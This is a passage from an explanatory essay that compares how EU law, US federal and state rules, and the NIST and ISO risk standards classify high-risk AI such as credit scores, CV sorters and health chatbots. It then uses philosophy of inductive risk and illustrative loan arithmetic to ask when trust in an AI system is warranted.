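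Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue its guidelines, but the Commission published the draft only on 19 May. In November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

EU lawmakers have also postponed the duties themselves. The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The rules for regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one of the missing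 standards and were still working on the rest, according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

A bank in late 2026 can therefore know that its credit model is high-risk before any of the resulting duties apply. Some models may avoid those duties for much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market when the rules start to apply fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could give private companies a reason to keep an old model rather than replace it with a better one.

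### When a score becomes a decision

The AI Act mostly classifies a system by what its provider intends it to do. How EU data protection law applies can also depend on how much people actually rely on the system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

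In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered what this means for credit scores in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

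The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could avoid the rules and the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

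The same score can therefore fall into different legal categories, depending on how much its users rely on it. Suppose two banks buy scores from the same agency. At the first, officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. At the second, officers read each file and refuse only 60. The score is probably an automated decision when supplied to the first bank, but may not be when supplied to the second. The agency's legal position depends partly on how carefully its customers' employees review applications.

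The Court didn't say how often a lender has to follow a score to draw strongly on it. It also didn't ask what lenders would have decided without the score. If officers at the first bank would have refused 90 of the 98 applicants after reading their files without a score, the score changed only eight decisions. The officers might still have relied on it in all 98 cases by using it instead of reading the files, but the refusal rate alone can't show whether they did.

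The AI Act avoids that problem for credit scores, since creating one is a listed use whether or not lenders rely on it. The Commission's draft also covers an agency that doesn't grant loans itself but passes its scores to lenders. This is much the same result as the Court's, but it is based on what the score is for. The two laws differ most when a lender ignores the score entirely. The score is then not a decision under the GDPR, but the system that produced it is still high-risk under the Act.

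### Three American rules

The United States has no single equivalent of the AI Act. Federal guidance and two state laws differ on how much the AI must influence a decision before they cover it.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers AI used by federal agencies. AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on things such as people's rights, safety, or access to credit and employment. This applies whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as screening applicants for federal jobs, but an agency can document why a particular system doesn't meet the definition. The memorandum doesn't apply to private banks or employers.

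California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover "significant decisions" about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using automated technology for such decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

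Colorado used the term "high-risk" in its 2024 AI law, but repealed that law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. These include decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and health care, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

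The replacement law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty of care that the old one would have placed on developers and users of AI to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado therefore changed the category's legal consequences as well as its name.

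The California and Colorado rules can treat the same loan decision differently. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing an applicant. The loan officer understands the prediction, compares it with the rest of the file, and agrees, though she could overrule it. California's rule doesn't apply, because she was properly involved, but Colorado's probably does if the recommendation materially influenced her. If she had refused the applicant without reading the file, her involvement would no longer keep the decision outside California's rule.

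California's approach gives businesses a reason to make employees review the AI's advice properly, but it leaves out decisions that a careful employee gets wrong because the AI's advice misled her. Colorado's approach covers more of these decisions, although a business may find it harder to tell whether advice materially influenced an employee than whether anyone reviewed it.

### Standards without a high-risk category

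Two widely used standards define risk but don't classify decisions as high-risk or not. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". NIST adapted its definition from ISO 31000, and both definitions include good effects as well as bad ones.

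The AI Act's definition is narrower because it mentions only harm. NIST's definition makes it easier than ISO's to see why a bank should count an applicant's losses, because NIST asks organisations to consider harm to people and the environment as well as to themselves. Under ISO 31000, a bank that wrongly refuses an applicant would focus on how the mistake affects its own objectives. If its only objective is profit, it may record the mistake as $900 in lost interest. The applicant's loss would matter in its own right only if the bank made fair treatment one of its objectives.

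Neither standard specifies how much risk is acceptable, so two banks could use the same framework and reach different conclusions about the same model. This flexibility helps a bank manage its own risk, but it would make the standards a weak basis for legal duties, because each bank could choose the estimates and tolerances that suited it.

### A credit score, a CV sorter and a health chatbot

A credit score, a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a general chatbot that gives health advice show how much these rules differ.

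| Rule | Credit score | CV-sorting tool | General chatbot giving health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk for essential loans | High-risk if it scores or ranks people | Not high-risk for health advice alone, unless it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | An automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it | Probably the same, if employers draw strongly on the ranking | Probably not |
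| M-25-21 | High-impact only in a federal agency, if it is a principal basis for the decision | Presumed high-impact in federal hiring | Not for a public chatbot that no agency uses |
| California | Lending is covered, but exemptions for credit and financial data remove many cases | Covered if nobody is properly involved | Probably not |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Covered if it materially influences the loan | Covered if it materially influences hiring | Probably not |
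| NIST and ISO 31000 | No fixed category | No fixed category | No fixed category |

The credit score and the CV tool are central examples for lawmakers, and the European Commission's general overview, *AI Act*, names both. Most disagreements about them concern their influence on decisions. Under the Commission's draft, a CV tool counts as high-risk if its shortlist appreciably influences recruiters, even if it doesn't decide who gets the job. This holds even when recruiters can overrule the ranking, because applicants near the bottom may never get a recruiter's attention.

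The chatbot is harder to classify. The woman who asks it whether she can combine a painkiller with her blood pressure tablets is both decision-maker and decision subject, because she is deciding about herself. Most of these rules cover cases where an organisation such as a bank or employer uses AI to grant or refuse someone something, and her case is different. But the wrong answer she receives may put her in hospital, while an applicant wrongly refused a small loan may be able to get one elsewhere.

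Annex III includes AI that determines eligibility for public healthcare and AI that prioritises emergency patients, but not AI that gives people health advice. A chatbot that gives such advice may still be a medical device if its provider intends it to diagnose or treat disease. If it is one, it counts as high-risk when the rules for medical devices require an outside body to assess it. A provider that offers a chatbot for general information will probably try to stay outside this category.

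A chatbot could be high-risk because employers might use it to rank CVs, even if its answers about tablets don't make it so. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly foreseeable ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising encouraged them.

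Classifying a chatbot as high-risk because it can rank job applicants wouldn't necessarily make its medical answers safer. The Commission says that providers of credit-scoring systems with several purposes should have to show compliance only for the high-risk purpose. If the Commission took the same approach to chatbots, a provider might have to check how its chatbot ranks job applicants but not whether it gives dangerous advice about medicines.

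The Act does give the woman some protection. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label doesn't show whether the content is true. Knowing the adviser is a chatbot might make her more cautious, though Zhou and colleagues found that even detailed warnings didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

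### What fixed lists gain and miss

The best argument for a fixed list, as for any label based on the kind of decision, is that nobody has to know a new system's error rate to apply it. If the law instead used a threshold for the probability and severity of harm, two companies selling almost identical credit models could make different assumptions and reach different conclusions about whether their models are high-risk. The more optimistic company would face fewer duties, and authorities would have to prove its estimate wrong.

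A list also helps applicants, because someone who suspects that a bank's AI treated him unfairly doesn't have to show that the system was likely to cause serious harm before the high-risk rules can apply. The list is the same across the EU, so a provider doesn't need a different classification for each country.

The list is less predictable in practice than this suggests. The Commission's draft takes almost 150 pages to explain Annex III and its exemption, and some of its distinctions seem hard to justify by the harm they prevent. For example, a system that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the interest rate is high-risk, but one that only sets the rate isn't, even if it uses data from a credit assessment. An applicant who pays too much interest because of an AI's mistake is equally badly off in both cases.

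The more serious objection is that lawmakers can list only the uses they think of. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT made general chatbots popular. Lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models, but didn't add personal health advice to Annex III. The Commission must review the list every year and can add new uses, but only within the existing eight areas. Advice to a person about her own medicines doesn't clearly belong to any of them, so Parliament and the Council might have to amend the Act to include it.

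The AI Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that has little influence on decisions, but it gives authorities no similar way to add a single unlisted system that turns out to be dangerous. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and product safety, still apply to that system, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

M-25-21 combines the two approaches. It lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but its general definition also covers unlisted uses. This keeps most of a list's predictability and reduces the chance of missing a serious risk. The EU couldn't copy it directly, because companies have more to gain than federal agencies from deciding that the general definition doesn't apply to them. It could instead let authorities, not providers, decide when an unlisted use is dangerous enough to be high-risk. Providers would have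 less certainty, but the law could cover a question like that of the woman with the tablets even if lawmakers hadn't foreseen it.

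## When trust is warranted under each definition

An AI system's legal category doesn't settle whether a loan officer should trust it. A credit model can be high-risk under the AI Act and still deserve her trust, and a chatbot outside the high-risk category may give dangerous advice. Jacovi and colleagues call her trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They hold that trust requires some risk, but their test doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence good enough for a $300 loan is also good enough for a $400,000 mortgage.

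### What she trusts the system to do

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) examines when it is warranted to trust an AI to do a particular thing, rather than when to trust AI in general. Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who discusses trust in an AI has to state the contract, meaning what the AI is trusted to do and in what circumstances. The circumstances matter because a medical model, for example, may classify patients well if they resemble the people in its training data but badly if they have unusual features.

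Suppose a loan officer uses a credit model that is right about only half of all applicants, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then shows that the model is right about 90 percent of salaried applicants and 10 percent of the self-employed, who apply in equal numbers. The model hasn't changed, but the officer can now trust its predictions for salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar example to argue that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its average accuracy than on whether the user can tell where it is likely to be right.

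A contract can also concern something other than accuracy. One proposal is to draw contracts from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover privacy, fairness and human oversight, among other things. Each contract needs its own evidence, since ten years of accurate credit scores would not show whether the bank keeps applicants' data safe.

### Trust with the right cause

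Suppose the officer trusts the system because its screens look professional. A developer with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good interface, so the two often go together. But if the model became less accurate, the screens would look the same and she would trust it as much as before. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call her trust unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails when she relies on it.

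One proposed test is to measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. The change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A bank could try this with old loan applications whose outcomes it knows, giving half of its loan officers the real model and half a weakened one. The officers would need to learn after each case whether the borrower repaid. Without that feedback, their trust could stay the same simply because they couldn't notice the difference.

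Sociologists usually call trust between people justified if the trusted person didn't betray it. Jacovi and colleagues reject judging trust in AI by its result. When a person who is able and willing to keep a promise catches a cold and can't, it is hard to assign blame, but an AI has no intentions and its abilities are well defined. Their approach suits lending, where following even a calibrated model's advice sometimes ends in default.

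However, their definition addresses where trust comes from, not whether there is too much of it. An officer who has seen ten good recommendations might trust the system completely. She would have trusted it less if it had performed worse, so her trust meets the definition, even though ten cases are weak evidence for complete trust.

McLeod's entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust is also sometimes justified when the trusted party isn't trustworthy. For example, a careful audit might miss a serious flaw in a credit model. An officer who relied on the audit would have good reasons to trust the model, but the model's trustworthiness couldn't have caused her trust, because the model wasn't trustworthy. The argument about stakes concerns how strong reasons like hers have to be.

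### Reasons and records

Jacovi and colleagues divide the sources of warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic. For intrinsic trust, the loan officer has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that reasoning has to match her own ideas about how to judge a loan. She may trust the model more if she finds that it gives weight to missed payments, but she should trust it less if it also gives weight to the number of commas in the applicant's covering letter.

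A clear explanation does not always help a user judge a chatbot's advice. A woman who asks about painkillers and blood pressure tablets may follow every step of the answer but not know enough about medicine to see which step is wrong. The explanation may also not reflect how the chatbot produced its advice. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) recommends directing users to important signs of reliability rather than to the system's assessments of itself.

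Extrinsic trust comes from how the system behaves. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from actual use, or results on a test set (cases with known answers). Actual use is the most realistic, but the bank can't choose which applicants turn up. With a test set, it can include enough people of different races to find out whether the model treats them equally.

Either way, the officer is trusting the evaluation as well as the model. The recorded answers must be correct, the cases must resemble those she will see, and the score must measure what she cares about. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) warns that good test results may not be enough to show an algorithm is reliable. People may also need a history of successful use, support from experts, or evidence of robustness, which roughly means that the algorithm keeps working when conditions change.

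### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence we need to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. No scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". On this view, a bank needs more evidence that a model is reliable before using it for mortgages than before using it only for small loans.

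Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be probable enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis and its probability are the same in both cases, so the stakes matter only to the decision about how to use the vaccine. Similarly, a bank's analysts could report a model's probable error rate and let managers decide which loans to use it for.

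Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which also requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. His argument isn't entirely convincing, because someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. The argument works better for a published error rate, since somebody had to decide that the figure was good enough to publish.

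Douglas (2000) gives a stronger reply to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She points out that scientists take inductive risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and interpret data. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better study, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. People who use the results may never learn about these choices, so they can't take the consequences into account themselves.

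A credit model's developers might likewise have to decide whether a payment that is 60 days late counts as a default, or what to do with applications that have missing incomes, but the officer sees only the model's output, "8 percent." *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies inductive risk to a machine-learning challenge about predicting people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could lead to less effective policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could waste public money and harm the people the policies are meant to help.

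Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence. A default would cost the officer her bonus. That affects how much evidence she should want before she treats a default as unlikely, but it doesn't make a default more likely.

### Whether stakes affect what people know

Some philosophers go further and hold that stakes affect what a person knows or is justified in believing, a view called pragmatic encroachment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) gives the example of someone who believes a sandwich is nut-free and then learns that a guest has a peanut allergy. She has learned nothing new about the sandwich, but on this view she may no longer be justified in believing it is nut-free.

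Gao's *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* describes Fantl and McGrath's argument for this view. Its premises are that people can know something despite a small chance of being wrong, and that they can act on what they know. Suppose it is Friday, and Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on when she deposits her cheque, she knows that the bank will be open tomorrow and can avoid today's long queue. If missing the deadline for the cheque would be disastrous, the same small chance of error makes it unreasonable to wait until tomorrow. She then can't act on her belief, so it isn't knowledge, even though her evidence is the same.

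Purists reply that knowledge depends only on things that bear on the truth, such as evidence and the reliability of Hannah's memory. They can deny that knowing something always entitles a person to act on it. Hannah may know that the bank opens on Saturdays and still have a good reason to check. Engel takes the purist side in *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value*, arguing that practical concerns can affect how people inquire and form beliefs but not the standards for evaluating those beliefs.

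Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, extend pragmatic encroachment to predictions made by AI. In their example, an algorithm estimates that one patient has a 75 percent chance of having flu and another has a 75 percent chance of having prostate cancer. They think the cancer prediction should require more tests, because a mistake would be more serious. More tests would make the estimate more certain, even if it stayed at 75 percent. Similarly, a loan officer should want to know whether an estimated 8 percent chance of default is based on 50 similar borrowers or 50,000.

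They add that the evidence required should depend on how people use the algorithm. An algorithm that makes life-or-death decisions by itself should need the most evidence, one that assists doctors should need less, and an online symptom checker should need less still, because its results have little effect on official medical care. Requiring so little evidence for symptom checkers seems wrong if people act on the results at home. If a mistaken result persuades someone not to see a doctor, they miss the visit where a doctor might have noticed the mistake.

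Whether purism applies to trust depends on what trust is. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* treats trusting an algorithm as taking its output to be sufficient for belief, and a purist would say that stakes don't affect whether this is warranted. On Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust also includes accepting vulnerability. Accepting a possible loss of $100,000 is a bigger commitment than accepting one of $100, and even a purist can agree that it calls for better evidence. The officer's estimate of the system's error rate should be the same for a small loan and a mortgage, but it may be accurate enough for her to accept only the smaller loss.

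### Which stakes count

If higher stakes call for more evidence, the definition of risk affects how much more is needed. Gao notes that philosophers often treat "stakes" as self-explanatory, although attempts to define the word precisely have had problems.

A bank that labels risk by the kind of decision would demand the same evidence that an AI system works for every loan. This rule is easy to apply and audit, but it would keep the bank from using a helpful system for $300 loans until the system was good enough for mortgages.

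If the bank defines risk as expected loss, it can ask for more evidence when more money is at risk. It can't calculate the expected loss without the error rate that the evidence is supposed to establish, but it can decide how much expected loss it will tolerate. If it tolerates $10 per loan and a mistake costs $6,000, it needs evidence that the error rate is below about 0.17 percent.

The perceptual definition raises a problem that philosophers have also discussed. Suppose Hannah has no idea that missing the deadline would be disastrous. Gao reports that Stanley thinks she still lacks knowledge because the stakes are high, while many others think that facts completely beyond her reach can't affect whether her belief is justified. The loan officers whose bank forgot to tell them about its new penalty are in much the same position. If only perceived stakes count, they need no extra evidence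 until they learn about the penalty.

Basing the required evidence on perceived risk seems fair to the officers, but it would let a careless officer get by with less evidence because she sees less danger. It would also ignore the applicant's losses if she never thinks about them. Perceived risk can help determine whether she trusts the system at all, but it's a poor standard for how much evidence she should have. That should depend on what could actually happen to her and to other people.

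### When checking pays

Whatever they think about knowledge, both sides can agree on when the officer should check a recommendation before following it. Checking takes time, and it only helps if the advice is wrong and she notices. It is worth doing when:

Error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of checking

If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and reading the file would reveal 60 percent of those mistakes, checking prevents a loss in 3 percent of cases. If her time costs $20, checking pays when a mistake would cost more than $20 ÷ 0.03, or about $667. For the $10,000 loan, where a mistake costs the bank $6,000, checking is worth $180 on average. For a $300 loan, it can't be worth more than about $9 unless the bank could lose more than it lent.

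An error here is advice the system wouldn't have given if it had worked properly, such as advice based on mistaking a yearly income for a monthly one. If the system accurately predicts an 8 percent chance of default and the borrower defaults, that isn't an error, because checking the file would have revealed no mistake.

The share of errors she can catch matters as much as the error rate. If reading the file revealed only 5 percent of mistakes, checking would be worthwhile only for potential losses above $8,000. The participants who studied X-rays for longer without becoming more accurate may have had similar trouble recognising mistakes. When people can't recognise mistakes, telling them to be more careful won't help much, and a second opinion or a smaller loan may be a better precaution.

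Checking can also do harm, because the officer may overrule good advice. If she overrules 2 percent of correct recommendations, at an assumed average cost of $100 each, the cost of each check rises by $1.90 and the threshold rises from $667 to $730.

The rule's answer also depends on whose loss it counts. If a default costs the officer $380 and checking takes $20 worth of her time, checking the $10,000 loan gains her only $11.40 on average, which is less than her time is worth. She therefore has a reason to skip a check that is worth $180 to the bank.

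One solution is to build the check into the system. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* recommends "calibrated friction", which means slowing users down in proportion to their risk of being misled. The bank could require officers to open the applicant's file before approving any loan on which it could lose more than $667.

### How many correct recommendations are enough

The checking rule requires an error rate, which nobody knows for a new system. Suppose the bank thoroughly reviews *n* recommendations and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is approximately 3/*n*.

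At this standard, 30 recommendations without an error are therefore enough to show that the error rate is below about 10 percent. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. The refund and fraud systems have these error rates, so the bank would need a thousand times as much evidence for the fraud system, even though both systems have an expected loss of $10 per decision.

The bound means that a system with a higher error rate would get through the review without a mistake less than 5 percent of the time, not that there is a 95 percent chance the true rate is below the bound. A good system can also fail the review, since one that is wrong in 1 percent of cases has only a 74 percent chance of getting 30 in a row right. If the bank finds one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the bank needs about 47 cases to show a rate below 10 percent.

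Choosing 95 percent is the kind of decision Rudner had in mind. He quotes a statistics textbook's remark that nothing is sacred about the usual levels. A bank that wanted 99 percent confidence would need about 46 recommendations without an error instead of 30. Jeffrey would presumably want the bank's analysts to report how probable each error rate is, and leave it to whoever decides when officers have to check to weigh the consequences.

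The 3/*n* rule and the checking rule together show how the evidence required should increase with the stakes. With the same assumed costs, checking a loan that could lose the bank $6,000 isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below about 0.56 percent. A cautious bank would therefore want about 540 recommendations without an error before letting officers skip the check. For a mortgage that could lose $100,000, it would want about 9,000. The increase follows from the costs alone, so a purist can accept it.

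These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and resemble the ones the officers will see. A record of 540 correct recommendations for salaried applicants shows little about the self-employed, and a recession could make the whole record outdated. The bank can find a misread income the same day but may need years to learn whether the predicted probabilities of default were accurate.

A small bank might not approve 9,000 mortgages in a decade, so it can't wait for such a record. It has to keep checking, limit how much it lends, or look for intrinsic evidence that the model judges applicants sensibly.

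### Four decisions compared

Four decisions show how the definitions of risk can come apart. All the percentages and amounts below are assumed.

| Decision | Label by kind | Expected loss from the AI's mistakes | What the decision-maker thinks she could lose | Is trust at issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | Low-stakes | 30% × $10 = $3 | $10 and an evening | Yes |
| Annotating clinical notes for an archive | High-stakes, if all medicine is | 2% × $5 = $0.10 | Nothing | No |
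| Approving a $10,000 loan | High-stakes | 5% × $6,000 = $300 | $380 of her pay | Yes |
| Judging the same loan in an experiment for a flat fee | High-stakes | None | Nothing | No |

According to "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2024), trust matters more in high-stakes uses, such as loan approval, than in low-stakes uses, such as predicting music preferences. That may be true, but someone choosing a film can still trust a recommendation, because she would be sorry to waste the evening. Her trust would be warranted if it came from the system's record of suggesting films she liked, or from reasons that fit her taste. About ten good suggestions in a row would show that the system disappoints her less than 30 percent of the time. The app's popularity wouldn't warrant her trust if the app would be just as popular with worse recommendations.

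The annotator marks every drug mentioned in old medical notes so that researchers can search them. She is paid by the hour, nobody traces mistakes back to her, and she doesn't mind making them. When she accepts the AI's suggestions, she is relying on it without trusting it. The hospital should still test the system, because its mistakes would harm the researchers' work. If doctors used her annotations to treat patients, and she knew and cared about this, she would have something to lose. Her trust would then be warranted only if someone who knows the drugs had tested the AI on notes with similar abbreviations and handwriting and found it reliable.

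The real loan involves risk under all three definitions. The officer's trust would be warranted if it came from a long record of correct recommendations for similar applicants, or from seeing that the model weighs income and past payments much as an experienced lender would. Until she has that evidence, she can still use the system if she checks its advice.

The participant in the experiment sees the same application and the same recommendation, but she gets her fee whatever she answers. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, she therefore has no trust that could be warranted. Mayer and colleagues would allow that her rating may reflect a real willingness to be vulnerable, but to be warranted, that willingness still needs a basis, which many experiments may not provide. Unlike Nizri and colleagues' participants, someone who never learns whether the AI was right has no record of its accuracy to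 judge it by. If she cannot judge its reasoning either, any trust she reports probably comes from something other than the AI's trustworthiness.
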